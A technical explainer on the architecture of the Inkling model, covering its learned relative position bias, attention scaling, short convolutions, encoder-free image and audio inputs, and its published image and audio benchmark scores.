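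Customers of Tinker, the company's own service, can't run such a test over the full window. At launch, Tinker's 256,000-token option cost twice as much per token as the 64,000-token one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). The limit has stayed about the same since then. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*, a page that already includes the November model Inkling 2 Small, lists about 262,000 tokens as the service's largest window. To use the remaining three quarters of Inkling's window, customers have to run the weights themselves or find another host that offers it.

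## How the model represents word order

Attention does not by itself account for word order, because neither the comparison of queries with keys nor the weighted sum of values uses the tokens' positions. For example, "The dog chased the cat." and "The cat chased the dog." mean different things, but in the first layer the same keys and values would precede the full stop in both sentences, so it would receive the same sum.

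The model still gets some information about word order because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. The word "chased" can attend to "dog" in one sentence and "cat" in the other, and later layers can use the difference. Some models rely on this in certain layers, an approach that Raschka's *Chapter 4 Concept Guides* lists as NoPE, for "no positional embeddings". Most large models add an explicit signal, usually RoPE. Inkling uses its own signal, which covers only nearby tokens.

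### How RoPE works

RoPE, or Rotary Positional Embedding, dates from 2021. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position in the text. The program splits each vector into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as a point on a plane. At position p it turns the point by the angle ωp, where ω is a fixed speed that differs from pair to pair. If R(p) stands for this rotation, the comparison between a query at position i and a key at position j becomes

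(R(i)q) · (R(j)k) = q · R(j − i)k

*Transformer Positional Encodings* shows that the score then depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on their positions in the text. Suppose a query and a key both consist of the single pair (1, 0), and ω is 0.1. Their product is 1.00 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 10 and −0.42 at distance 20. The product at distance 10 is the same whether the tokens are at positions 5 and 15 or at 5,005 and 5,015.

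The rotation speeds are fixed, so RoPE adds no parameters. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) find it odd that most position schemes are designed by people and stay fixed during training, even though language models learn nearly everything else from data.

RoPE works less well on texts longer than the training examples. The slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions may complete only part of a turn within the training length, so a longer text produces angles that did not occur in training. Developers usually address this by slowing the rotations and training the model a little more on long texts.

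### A learned bias for every distance

Inkling leaves queries and keys unrotated and adds a number to the attention score instead. Each layer makes a fourth vector, r, alongside the query, key and value. It has 16 numbers per head. A learned matrix P holds another 16 numbers for every distance up to a limit L, which the configuration calls the extent. With the query at position i and the key at position j, the score is

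sᵢⱼ = α(qᵢ · kⱼ) + rᵢ · P[i − j]  if i − j is less than L

sᵢⱼ = α(qᵢ · kⱼ)  otherwise

The first term compares content, and the second is the relative position bias. Each head has its own r, but all 64 heads in a layer share one P. A comment in the Transformers code from Hugging Face (2026) describes P as a bank of "bias-vs-distance profiles". Each of P's 16 rows is a curve with one value per distance, and the bias is the sum of these curves weighted by r.

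In the phrase "a red car and a blue car", suppose an attention head at the last word has to find the colour of that car. "Blue" is one token back and "red" is five tokens back. The table uses made-up numbers, with a content score of 2.0 for both colours and two curves in P instead of 16.

| | "blue", distance 1 | "red", distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First curve in P | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second curve in P | −0.1 | −0.5 |
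| Bias if r = (1, 2) | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| Total score | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Share of the attention these two receive | 91% | 9% |
| Bias if r = (0, −2) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total score | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Share of the attention these two receive | 31% | 69% |

Without the bias, each colour would get 50%. With the same P, r = (1, 2) makes the head favour the nearer word and r = (0, −2) makes it favour the farther one. The model computes r from the current token's vector, so a head can attend one step back from a noun and much further back from a closing bracket.

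In the code, the bias depends on the query token and its distance from the earlier key token, but not on the key token's content. Raschka instead describes the bias as coming "from the query and key states".

The learned matrices that produce r have 6.3 million parameters per layer, or 415 million in all, about 1% of the active parameters. The P matrices add 0.6 million. The earlier count of attention parameters includes the matrices for r.

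The factor α is 1/128, whereas most transformers would use 1/√128 for heads of this size. Inkling can use the smaller factor because it first normalises every query and key to a standard length. It then multiplies each of the 128 numbers in a query or key by a learned gain. If all the gains were one, content scores could only range from −1 to 1, so the gains determine how much more weight a head can give one token than another on content alone.

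### Where the idea comes from

Thinking Machines credits two papers from 2018: *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* by Peter Shaw and colleagues, and *Music Transformer* by Cheng-Zhi Anna Huang and colleagues. Shaw's method learns a vector a for each distance d and adds it to the key, which gives

q · (k + a_d) = q · k + q · a_d

The second product is a bias that depends on the current token and the distance, as in Inkling. *Music Transformer* applied relative positions to long pieces of music and introduced a way to compute them with far less memory.

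Unlike Shaw's method, Inkling computes each bias by multiplying the distance vector by a separate 16-number feature instead of the full 128-number query, which takes an eighth of the arithmetic. Inkling also applies no bias to distances beyond the cutoff, whereas Shaw's method gives them all the same learned vector.

A simpler version appeared in 2019 in Google's T5 model, which learns one number for each distance between tokens and adds it to the attention score regardless of the token. interdb.jp's *Positional Encoding* recounts this history and concludes that relative encoding showed promise in areas such as music but didn't consistently beat absolute positions elsewhere. RoPE followed in 2021 and most developers of large models adopted it, but Inkling returns to the older line of work.

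### No position term beyond 1,024 tokens

The bias extends over 512 tokens in the local layers and 1,024 in the global layers, according to the configuration that Red Hat AI hosts. That covers the whole window in a local layer but only the most recent 0.1% or less of a full context in a global layer, where attention to older tokens depends on content alone.

Suppose a contract sets a fee of $100 at token 10,000 and changes it to $120 at token 60,000, and a question about the fee comes at token 150,000. Both amounts are far outside the extent, so a global layer has no explicit signal that one clause comes after the other. The model has to identify the newer clause from its content, such as the word "amended" or a date, or from information about order that earlier layers added to the tokens' vectors. Local layers can pass on a preference for recent tokens in this way, but how precise that preference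 is in Inkling is unknown.

The cutoff also has an advantage, because any training text longer than 1,024 tokens uses every entry in P, and a longer text at inference never needs an entry that training missed. A table covering a million distances would have many poorly trained entries, since long distances are rare in training data and short texts don't contain them at all. *HOMLP Appendix D*, part of a machine-learning textbook, gives the example of a 100-token sequence, which contains 198 pairs one step apart, counted in both directions, but only two pairs 99 steps apart. This may be why Thinking Machines stopped at 1,024, although the company gives no reason.

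### Sharper attention in very long texts

To counter the dilution of attention in long texts, Inkling multiplies the scores in its global layers by a factor τ. If n is the number of tokens up to and including the current one, the Transformers code computes

τ(n) = 1 + 0.1 × ln(max(1, n / 128,000))

The factor τ is exactly 1 up to 128,000 tokens, so it has no effect there. It rises to 1.206 at one million tokens and 1.210 at the end of the context window. The code multiplies both the query and the position bias by τ, so content and position keep their relative importance. The stored keys don't change, because τ applies to the attending token. LMSYS points out that local layers don't need the adjustment, since their attention window never grows.

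The 21% increase is applied inside an exponential, so it can change the attention weights by more than 21%. In the earlier example of one relevant token among n irrelevant ones, the score lead needed for half of the attention falls from ln(n) to ln(n)/τ.

| Tokens so far | τ | Lead needed without scaling | Lead needed in Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 1.000 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 262,144 | 1.072 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
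| 524,288 | 1.141 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.210 | 13.9 | 11.5 |

In this simplified case, the factor slightly more than cancels the dilution. A coefficient of 1/ln(128,000), or about 0.085, would keep the required lead constant, and Inkling uses 0.1. The factor works less well in real texts, because some irrelevant tokens also have high scores and it enlarges those scores along with the right token's.

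*Scale-invariant attention* (2025) studies this problem in models trained with a partial form of RoPE. Without scaling, attention became more diffuse as the context grew. The paper tests scaling by the logarithm of the length, which is close to what Inkling does, and proposes an alternative meant to keep attention focused "without sacrificing attention over the local context". Sharpening can weaken local attention because a strong distant match then takes weight from nearby tokens. Inkling's 55 local layers offer some protection because they exclude distant tokens.

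### The claim that it beats RoPE

Thinking Machines writes that its position encoding "performs better and extrapolates better to longer sequences" than RoPE. The sentence begins "We find", which implies internal experiments, but the company published none of them, so the tested lengths and the version of RoPE are unknown.

Some outside evidence supports the claim of better extrapolation. In *Why Every LLM Uses RoPE (Even When It Doesn't Extrapolate)*, Singh trained small models on a toy task with sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. With RoPE, accuracy fell from 1.000 at 64 tokens to 0.886 at 128, 0.602 at 256 and 0.328 at 512. Learned absolute positions did worse, falling to 0.133 at 512. ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty proportional to distance from the attention score, stayed at 0.999 throughout. Like Inkling's method, ALiBi adds a distance term to the score and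 leaves queries and keys unrotated.

ALiBi differs from Inkling's method at long distances. Its penalty keeps growing with distance, which holds attention near the current token, while Inkling's bias stops at 1,024 tokens and so treats all tokens beyond that equally. A toy task at 512 tokens is also weak evidence about a large model at 500,000. And Singh ran RoPE unmodified past its training length, which developers of long-context models normally avoid. It would be more useful to compare Inkling's method with RoPE after the usual extension, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its researchers did that.

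Inkling's method can also expose the model to unfamiliar input. The factor τ reaches 1.21 only near the end of the context window. The length of the longest training texts is undisclosed, but if they were much shorter than the window, the higher values of τ would first occur when the model is in use.

There is much less evidence for the claim that the bias "performs better" than RoPE, presumably at ordinary lengths. RoPE is still being studied. In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) varied the share of each vector that is rotated, a question they call largely unexplored. An advantage over one version of RoPE might therefore disappear against another. The claim is plausible, since a bias that adapts to each token can express more than a fixed rotation speed, but RoPE's wide adoption suggests that any gain at ordinary lengths is small.

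### Short convolutions

Inkling has one more component that is sensitive to order. A short convolution is a small filter that blends a token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. If x is one number, or channel, in a vector, and t is the token's position, the filter computes

yₜ = xₜ + w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + w₃xₜ₋₃

Suppose a channel has the values 1, 0, 2 and 4 at four successive tokens, and the weights w₀ to w₃ are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, where w₀ applies to the current token and w₃ to the token three positions back. The result for the fourth token is its own value plus the weighted sum of all four values, or 4 + (0.1 × 4) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 0) + (−0.3 × 1) = 5.1. Because each distance has its own weight, swapping two of the earlier tokens changes the result. Each channel has its own four weights and doesn't mix with the others.

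The announcement mentions convolutions "at two points", but each point covers two filters. The documentation for vLLM lists four per layer:

1. on the keys
2. on the values
3. on the output of attention
4. on the output of the feed-forward block, which in most layers means the combined output of the experts

The last two filters act just before the layer adds the output to the residual stream. If C is such a filter, the layer's two steps are h′ = h + C(A(h)) and h″ = h′ + C(F(h′)). The experts still process each token separately, but the fourth filter passes part of their output to the next three tokens.

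The filter on the keys can save the model a layer when it completes a repeated phrase. Suppose a text mentions "Mira Murati" once, and "Mira" appears again much later. To predict "Murati", an ordinary transformer typically uses one layer to mark the earlier "Murati" as following "Mira" and a later layer to search for that mark. With the filter, the key of "Murati" already contains part of the key of "Mira", so a query from the second "Mira" can find it in a single layer. This works at any distance. In the global layers, a clause 500,000 tokens back gets no position bias, but its keys still carry the order of neighbouring words.

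The filters have 4.2 million parameters in total. They cover 16,384 channels in each local layer and 14,336 in each global layer, with four weights per channel. Running them takes about 8.5 million operations per token, which is 0.01% of the arithmetic for the model's weights. The program must store three earlier values per channel, or about 3.2 million numbers per conversation, and Raschka notes that this memory doesn't grow with the text. The main difficulty is for the engineers who serve the model, because both the filters and the position bias need special kernels to run fast.

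### What research on similar filters has found

Raschka compares Inkling with Kimi Linear, an earlier and smaller model from Moonshot AI that also uses filters four tokens long. Kimi Linear has them only in the 20 of its 27 layers that replace ordinary attention with a compact running memory, whereas Inkling uses ordinary attention in every layer and puts four filters in each.

Much of the evidence for short convolutions comes from designs like Kimi Linear's, which use linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that takes less compute. *Test-Time Forecasting* (2026) calls the convolutions crucial for retrieval in such models. It also proves that a filter only two tokens long lets a linear attention layer carry out an exact step of gradient descent on a forecasting problem. These results don't carry over directly to ordinary attention, which can look up exact details about recent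 tokens that linear attention's compact memory has trouble preserving.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's work on "Canon layers" is closer to Inkling's case because it includes ordinary transformers. A Canon layer is a filter of the same kind, four tokens long with separate weights for each channel. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained models on synthetic tasks that each isolate one ability, because chance can hide the differences between architectures in ordinary training at small scale. The filters roughly doubled the models' reasoning depth and let transformers without position encoding match those with RoPE. The second result is the best outside support for Inkling's design, whose global layers have convolutions but no position term for most of the text.

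*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) extends the work to models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It explains the filters with a copying example much like the "Mira Murati" one, but reports that most of the gain comes from later layers, so easier copying is only part of the explanation. The filters in the 8-billion-parameter model have 5.5 million parameters, more than all of Inkling's filters combined.

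Inkling is over a hundred times larger than that model and places its filters differently. The full Canon design also filters the queries and the inside of the feed-forward block. Its other two filters come before attention and the feed-forward block, while Inkling puts the corresponding filters after them. The Canon results make it likely that Inkling's filters help, but they can't show how much. The benefit could be smaller in a very large model, which has more layers in which to learn the same local patterns without filters.

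### Why the separate effects are unknown

Hugging Face's intuition is that the convolutions take over local work and free attention and the experts for other things, but neither company published a test of this. Raschka asks for ablations of the convolutions, the relative position bias, and an extra normalisation step that Inkling applies to each token's vector before the first layer.

Testing the convolutions and the bias one at a time might give misleading results, because both provide information about the order of nearby tokens. If developers trained a model without the convolutions, the bias could partly compensate, and vice versa. Each feature could then look unimportant even if the model badly needed one of the two. Separating their effects would take at least four models trained on the same data: one with both features, one with neither, and one with each alone.

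Outsiders can do part of this with the released weights. They can plot the 16 curves in each P matrix to see whether the bias fades towards 1,024 tokens or stops abruptly. They can also switch off the convolutions to measure how much the finished model depends on them, but this would not show whether a model trained without them would have been worse.

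## How images, sound and video enter the model

Inkling's 66 layers work on vectors of 6,144 numbers, whether the vectors represent text, images or sound. For text, the embedding table supplies one vector per token. Two small components supply the vectors for images and sound. Together they have about 92 million parameters, or 0.01% of the model. Thinking Machines Lab describes the design as encoder-free.

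### Models with and without encoders

An encoder is a large separate network that turns an image or a recording into vectors before the language model processes them. Developers usually train it first, on a separate task. A typical vision encoder has been trained to match pictures with their captions, so its vectors already represent objects and scenes. A small adapter then converts the vectors to the language model's width. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni has one encoder for images and another for sound. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has a vision encoder with about 400 million parameters and doesn't accept sound.

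The name "encoder-free" is slightly misleading, because Inkling's configuration file has a setting called "vision encoder type" and the model card calls the image component a "hierarchical patch encoder". This component still has about 84 million parameters, a fifth as many as Kimi K2.5's encoder. More importantly, Kimi K2.5's encoder has attention layers that compare the parts of an image with each other, while Inkling's component converts each part separately and leaves all comparison to the main model. Thinking Machines also trained the component from scratch instead of starting from a vision network that was already trained.

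The main argument for an encoder is that it has already learned from a very large number of captioned images, so the language model needs less image data of its own. An encoder also lets every part of an image draw on every other part, while a language model normally processes its input in one direction. It can also condense its input into fewer vectors.

The argument against encoders is that their training task determines what information they keep. A network trained to match images with captions may lose the exact position of a line on a chart, and one trained to transcribe speech may lose a sarcastic tone. The language model can't recover what the encoder dropped. Developers can reduce this problem by continuing to train the encoder together with the language model, but they must then balance and serve two large networks.

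Which design is better therefore depends largely on the amount of training data. A ready-made encoder helps a lot when a developer has few images. With trillions of tokens of mixed data, it helps less and its limitations matter more. Thinking Machines has published no comparison between Inkling and a version with encoders. Inkling's image scores are close to those of Kimi K2.5, so a model without a large encoder can be competitive. But the scores can't settle which design is better, because the two models also differ in data, training and size.

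### From pixels to a vector

Inkling's software cuts an image into square patches of 40×40 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch contains 4,800 numbers. A small four-layer network, called a hierarchical multilayer perceptron (hMLP), turns them into one vector of 6,144 numbers. Thinking Machines credits the method to *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers*, a 2022 paper by Hugo Touvron and colleagues.

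The hMLP merges pixels in stages. Its first layer works on squares of 5×5 pixels, and each later layer joins the results from neighbouring squares. The configuration gives only the patch size and the number of layers, and the code from Hugging Face calculates the rest:

| Layer | Area covered by each result | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×5 pixels | 75 | 128 | 9,600 |
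| 2 | 10×10 pixels | 512 | 320 | 163,840 |
| 3 | 40×40 pixels | 5,120 | 4,800 | 24.6 million |
| 4 | 40×40 pixels in two frames | 9,600 | 6,144 | 59.0 million |

The second layer, for example, joins four squares of 128 numbers each into 512 inputs. After each of the first three layers, the program rescales the result and applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU. Without such a function between them, the four layers would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

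These sizes can be checked against a miniature copy of Inkling with random weights, which tiny-random published for debugging. The copy has only two image layers. In its printed structure, the first layer takes 300 numbers as input and the second takes 10,240. The same calculation gives exactly those figures for a two-layer stack.

According to a comment in Hugging Face's code, the number of channels grows "to avoid information bottlenecks", and the sizes for a still image are consistent with this. A 10×10 square has 300 colour values, and the hMLP represents it with 320 numbers. A whole patch has 4,800 values and is represented with 4,800 numbers, then 6,144. The hMLP therefore has room to pass on everything in the patch. It has little need to filter for what is important, whereas an encoder trained on captions does a lot of this filtering.

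The hMLP performs about 230 million operations on each patch, and the main model then performs about 82 billion. More than 99% of the computation for each patch therefore takes place in the layers that also process text.

### How many tokens an image takes

Every patch becomes one token, and an image of 1,200×800 pixels has 30 columns and 20 rows of patches. That makes 600 tokens.

In its tests, the company used more tokens for images of this size. According to a note under the results in the Thinking Machines Lab model card, the company enlarged every image whose long edge was below 2,048 pixels, setting that edge to twice its original length or 2,048 pixels, whichever was smaller. Doubling the example image's long edge would give 2,400 pixels, so the limit applies and the image becomes 2,048×1,365 pixels, or 51.2×34.1 patches. That makes 1,734 tokens if the software drops incomplete patches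 at the edges and 1,820 if it pads them, roughly three times the original number in either case.

| Image size in pixels | Tokens at original size | Tokens after the resizing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40×40 | 1 | 4 |
| 512×384 | 108 to 130 | 475 to 520 |
| 1,200×800 | 600 | 1,734 to 1,820 |
| 4,096×4,096 | 10,404 to 10,609 | Unchanged |

The smallest and largest sizes in the table are the model card's recommended limits for each dimension. About 98 images of the largest size would fill the context window.

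Enlarging an image spreads its existing detail over more tokens, without adding any. Suppose a scanned contract has letters 6 pixels wide on lines 13 pixels apart. One patch of 40×40 pixels then contains about 20 letters, which a single vector has to represent. After the enlargement in the example, a patch contains about 7. Smaller patches would also spread the detail over more tokens. Vision encoders commonly use patches of 14 or 16 pixels, although many then merge them in groups of four.

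Hugging Face's reference page for the Thinking Machines Lab model lists two image options that match this rule: a scaling factor for the long edge and a cap on how far it can grow. Developers can turn off the enlargement, which cuts the token count by about two thirds for an image like the one above, but their results may then fall below the published ones, especially on documents and charts with small print.

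Tinker customers don't have to cut up images themselves. According to Thinking Machines Lab's documentation page *Images*, they supply a PNG or JPEG file, and the company's software calculates the number of tokens from its width and height. One example in the package's documentation gives 256 tokens for a 512×512-pixel image. With 40-pixel patches, neither the original nor the enlarged image would produce that number, so it is probably a placeholder.

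### How the model can tell where a patch is

Unlike many vision encoders, the hMLP doesn't add a row or column number to each patch. Inkling's attention layers measure position only as distance along the sequence. Software normally lists patches row by row from the top left. If Inkling's software does the same, each patch in the enlarged example comes 51 or 52 tokens after the one directly above it, while in a narrower image the distance might be 20 tokens. The model has to infer the row width from the image's content.

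A local layer's 512-token window covers about the last ten rows of the enlarged image, so only the 11 global layers can connect the top of the image with the bottom.

vLLM processes images the way the text model processes text, with each token attending only to earlier tokens. A patch in the top row therefore can't use information from the rows below it, even if they would clarify what it depicts. The tokens of a question placed after the image can attend to all the patches, so the model can still combine information from the whole image at that point. Putting the question before the image may also help, because the patches can then attend to the question. Thinking Machines has not published a test of either order.

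### From sound to a vector

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, 16,000 per second in the format the model card recommends. Inkling uses a much more compact description, the mel spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The bands follow the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch. They are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones because human hearing separates low notes more finely.

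Inkling rounds the spectrogram to a few fixed levels. This is dMel, short for discretised mel, which Richard He Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024. With the settings in Red Hat AI's copy of the configuration and the defaults in the public code, the procedure has six steps:

1. The program takes a window of 0.1 seconds, or 1,600 measurements.
2. A Fourier transform separates the sound into its frequencies and gives the energy of each.
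3. The program adds up the energy within each of 80 mel bands.
4. It takes the logarithm to base 10 of each sum, since people also hear loudness in ratios.
5. It limits the results to the range from −7 to 2 and sorts each one into one of 16 levels.
6. It looks up a learned vector for each band at its level and adds the 80 vectors together.

If ℓ₁ to ℓ₈₀ are the levels and E is the table of learned vectors, the vector for one slice of sound before a final rescaling is

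a = E[1, ℓ₁] + E[2, ℓ₂] + … + E[80, ℓ₈₀]

If one band has an energy of 0.1, its logarithm is −1, which falls into level 10 on a scale from 0 to 15. The program then fetches the vector for that band at level 10. Each band has its own vector for each level, because the same loudness means something different at another pitch. The table therefore has 80 × 16 = 1,280 rows, and the same number appears in the printed structure of the debugging copy. Each level covers roughly a fourfold range of energy, and the whole scale covers a factor of a billion.

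The model can represent 16⁸⁰ different slices of sound with 1,280 stored vectors. But each band contributes to the sum independently of the others, so the embedding has no separate vector for a combination of bands. A vowel depends on which bands are loud at the same time, so the main model's layers have to detect these combinations.

### Why dMel instead of learned audio tokens

Rounding discards information, and the spectrogram also leaves out the exact timing of the sound waves within a window. Each level needs 4 bits, so a slice takes 320 bits. At 20 slices a second, that is 6,400 bits per second, compared with 256,000 for an ordinary 16-bit recording at the same sampling rate.

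The usual alternatives use another trained network to convert speech into tokens, and they lose information less predictably. According to the summary of *dMel*, these tokens may capture the content of speech but lose the sound of the voice, or the reverse. A fixed spectrogram avoids this trade-off and needs no training. In their own tests with a transformer for speech and text, Bai and colleagues found that dMel performed better than existing methods of turning speech into tokens. This supports using dMel over other audio tokens, but it doesn't show whether dMel is better than an encoder like Qwen3-Omni's, which passes on unrounded vectors.

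The conversion is a fixed calculation, so it can run anywhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *Audio*, a guide for Tinker users, explains that the company's package decodes the recording, changes its sampling rate if necessary and computes the dMel levels on the user's computer. The package accepts MP3 and FLAC files as well as the WAV format named in the model card.

### The length of a slice and the cost of a recording

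In the default settings of Hugging Face's code, each audio token describes a window of 100 milliseconds, and a new window starts every 50 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows overlap by half. Hugging Face's introduction to the model describes chunks of 100 milliseconds, which matches the window length, but the 50-millisecond spacing determines the number of tokens.

The model card recommends recordings of up to 20 minutes, which come to 24,000 tokens at 20 tokens per second. Calculating from the window length instead of the spacing between windows would incorrectly give 12,000. The 24,000 figure assumes the library's defaults, which the settings file released with the model could override. For example, the library's default for the audio component is 256 loudness levels, but the released configuration uses 16. The processor's other audio defaults, 80 bands and a range from −7 to 2, match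 the release.

Speech takes more tokens as audio than as text. A 20-minute talk at 150 words per minute has 3,000 words, or about 4,000 text tokens, compared with 24,000 tokens for the audio. But the audio also gives the model the speaker's tone, pauses and background noise, which a transcript omits.

Audio of the recommended maximum length takes up 24,000 tokens, or 2.3% of the context window, which could hold over 14 hours of sound, so the window's size has little to do with the limit. The company doesn't explain the limit, but a likely reason is that Inkling was trained or tested mostly on shorter recordings.

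Inkling's audio timing is coarse compared with that of speech recognition programs, which often use windows of about 25 milliseconds and start a new one every 10 milliseconds. The coarse timing saves tokens, and each local layer can cover the last 25.6 seconds of sound. But a 100-millisecond window blurs very short events, such as the burst of air that distinguishes a "p" from a "b", because it mixes the burst with the vowel after it. The overlap between windows helps a little, and the model can often identify the word from its context.

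### The video pathway

The last layer of the hMLP joins two frames. In a video, the hMLP would take the same 40×40 patch from two successive frames, 4,800 numbers from each, and turn them into a single token. Motion within the patch would appear as a difference between the two halves of the input. A still image has only one frame, so the software has to fill the second frame's place, for example by repeating the image.

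When the two frames are different, the hMLP does have to compress, because it maps 9,600 numbers to a vector of 6,144. Successive frames are usually so similar that little information should be lost.

Pairing frames halves the number of tokens, but video would still use many. A 1,200×800-pixel clip, sampled at two frames per second and not enlarged, would take 600 tokens per second of video. Ten minutes would take 360,000 tokens, about a third of the context window.

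The weights can therefore accept pairs of frames, and Thinking Machines probably trained them on real pairs, since pretraining included video. A developer who wants to use this ability would have to guess some details, because the company hasn't disclosed how many frames per second it used, how it combined the pictures with the soundtrack, or whether any training after pretraining included video. Hugging Face's engineers tried Inkling on images and sound, but not on video.

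Fine-tuning for video would also require custom software. Thinking Machines Lab's *tml-renderers 0.4.2* (2026), the November version of the package that prepares inputs for Tinker, has message types for images and audio but none for video. NVIDIA's fine-tuning guide for Inkling has only one training recipe, which uses medical images.

A simpler workaround is to send selected frames as separate images. At two frames per second, this takes 1,200 tokens per second for the same clip, or about 3,500 with the usual enlargement. It uses only the documented image input, but the prompt has to include each frame's time in the clip. The result also depends on how well Inkling compares images.

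### One sequence and one set of experts

Text, images and sound are combined in a single sequence. The software first writes a sequence of ordinary token numbers. For each image, it inserts a start marker and then one placeholder per patch. For sound, it inserts a different marker and one placeholder per slice. It then replaces the placeholders with the vectors from the two components, and stops with an error if the numbers of placeholders and vectors don't match.

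The program brings the vectors from all three sources to a common scale before the first layer. Without this step, image vectors might be much larger than text vectors and dominate the sums in the residual stream.

If a user sends the enlarged photograph from the earlier example with a ten-second spoken question, the sequence contains about 1,800 image tokens and 200 audio tokens, not counting the markers. In the local layers, the last audio token can attend to the rest of the question but only to about the last 300 image tokens. In layer 6, the first global layer, it can attend to every image token.

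Inkling's ordinary attention layers combine images with text from the start, so it has none of the special layers that some older models use for this. A comment in vLLM's code correctly says that Inkling has no "cross-modal fusion", and *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a commentary on the company's related models, correctly calls the same approach "early fusion".

The router also treats all tokens alike, with no separate signal for the type of input. Some experts may still process mostly images or mostly sound if the router learned to send them those tokens during training. Anyone with the weights could check by counting how often the router picks each expert for each type of input.

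Sharing all the layers should make it easier to apply knowledge from text to an image or a recording. But because text, images and sound also share the same parameters, training on one can make the model worse at another, so a developer has to balance them. It's unclear from Inkling's published results how much training on images and sound helped or hurt its text abilities, because the company didn't release a text-only version for comparison.

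### Interaction models

Thinking Machines says it built Inkling this way because a major goal was for it to serve as the background reasoning model in a system of "interaction models", the company's term for models that let people work with an AI through live voice and vision. *Thinking Machines Interaction Models vs Alternatives* (2026), published by the competitor Inworld AI, dates the release of the first one, TML-Interaction-Small, to 11 May 2026.

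Most chat systems wait for the user to finish and then reply. According to *Native Interaction Models*, an interaction model alternates between input and output in 200-millisecond slices, so it can listen, watch and speak at nearly the same time. It can react to an interruption without separate software to decide whose turn it is. As the term "background" implies, Inkling works on harder problems while the faster interaction model keeps up the conversation.

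The interaction models take in sound and images the same way Inkling does, using dMel for sound and 40×40-pixel patches with an hMLP for images. Unlike Inkling, they also accept video and have a component that produces speech.

An encoder-free design suits live conversation. The vector for a slice of sound depends on only 100 milliseconds of audio, so it is ready almost at once and never changes. An encoder that compares sounds across a long stretch has to wait for more audio or revise its earlier results. Encoders that work in short blocks reduce the delay but lose some of the context that makes an encoder useful.

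Inworld AI sells the main alternative, a chain of separate models that recognise speech, compose a reply and speak it. Customers can choose among hundreds of language models to compose the reply. In a basic chain, the language model receives only a transcript, so it can't detect hesitation or two people talking at once.

The company's reason explains why Inkling needs to understand images and sound, but it doesn't fully explain why the model has no encoders. A background model doesn't have to meet a 200-millisecond deadline, and Qwen3-Omni accepts images and sound with encoders. The announcement says only that the choice is "consistent with the interaction model design". With a consistent design, the company can maintain one set of input software and could pass the same patches and dMel levels to both models. Those advantages matter little to customers who only want to analyse documents or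 recordings, for whom the quality of Inkling's answers is a better basis for judging the design.

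## Results on image and audio tests

Thinking Machines Lab published scores for Inkling on three audio tests and two image tests. Among the open-weight models in its tables, Inkling is far ahead on one audio test and roughly level with the best on the other two. Several open-weight models score higher on the image tests.

### What each test asks

Audio MC, short for Audio MultiChallenge, tests spoken conversation. According to the *AudioMultiChallenge* page of Scale AI, which runs the test, it has 452 recorded conversations of three to eight turns. The speakers hesitate, correct themselves mid-sentence and talk over background noise. The model may have to remember an early instruction or apply a later correction. Another AI model grades only the last reply, which must meet all of about four yes-or-no criteria. Scores are low partly because the people who recorded the conversations kept going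 until an AI model made a mistake.

MMAU consists of multiple-choice questions about clips of speech, music and everyday sounds. VoiceBench grades a model's written replies to spoken requests like those a voice assistant would receive.

In MMMU Pro, the model must interpret images to answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in 30 subjects, from art to medicine. CharXiv has questions about charts from scientific papers. The company reports results on CharXiv's reasoning questions, which require combining information from several parts of a chart.

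### The company's scores

The table's figures come from the Inkling announcement, except those for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, which come from the Inkling-Small model card. A dash means Thinking Machines gave no score. All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro have open weights.

| Test | Inkling | Qwen3-Omni | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | MiMo V2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio MC | 56.6% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% | – | 66.8% |
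| MMAU | 77.2% | 77.5% | 76.7% | 73.6% | – | 82.5% |
| VoiceBench | 91.4% | 88.8% | 89.4% | 86.4% | – | 94.3% |
| MMMU Pro | 73.5% | 60.0% | 53.0% | 75.4% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| CharXiv | 78.1% | 61.1% | 63.6% | 81.0% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| CharXiv with Python | 82.0% | – | – | – | 86.7% | 89.9% |

Inkling is more than 30 times as large as Qwen3-Omni, which has about 30 billion parameters, but its size seems to help on only some audio tasks. It leads Qwen3-Omni by 32 points on Audio MC, where a model must keep track of instructions and corrections over several turns. It trails by 0.3 points on MMAU, which depends more on recognising sounds. So Inkling's advantage in audio probably comes more from the main model's reasoning than from better sound recognition.

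MiMo V2.5 has about a third as many parameters as Inkling. It scores lower than Inkling on all three audio tests but higher on both image tests.

Charts often contain print too small to read at normal size. Inkling can write Python code to crop and enlarge part of an image, which raised its CharXiv score by 3.9 points. Similar tools raised Kimi K2.6's score by 6.3 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 9.7. Inkling trails Gemini by 2.1 points without tools and by 7.9 with them.

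### Conditions behind the scores

Thinking Machines ran Inkling at a thinking effort of 0.99, close to the top of the scale that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Customers who choose a lower setting to save time or money may get worse results, because reasoning can greatly affect scores on these tests. On Audio MC, for example, Scale AI measured 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and 40.0% with it.

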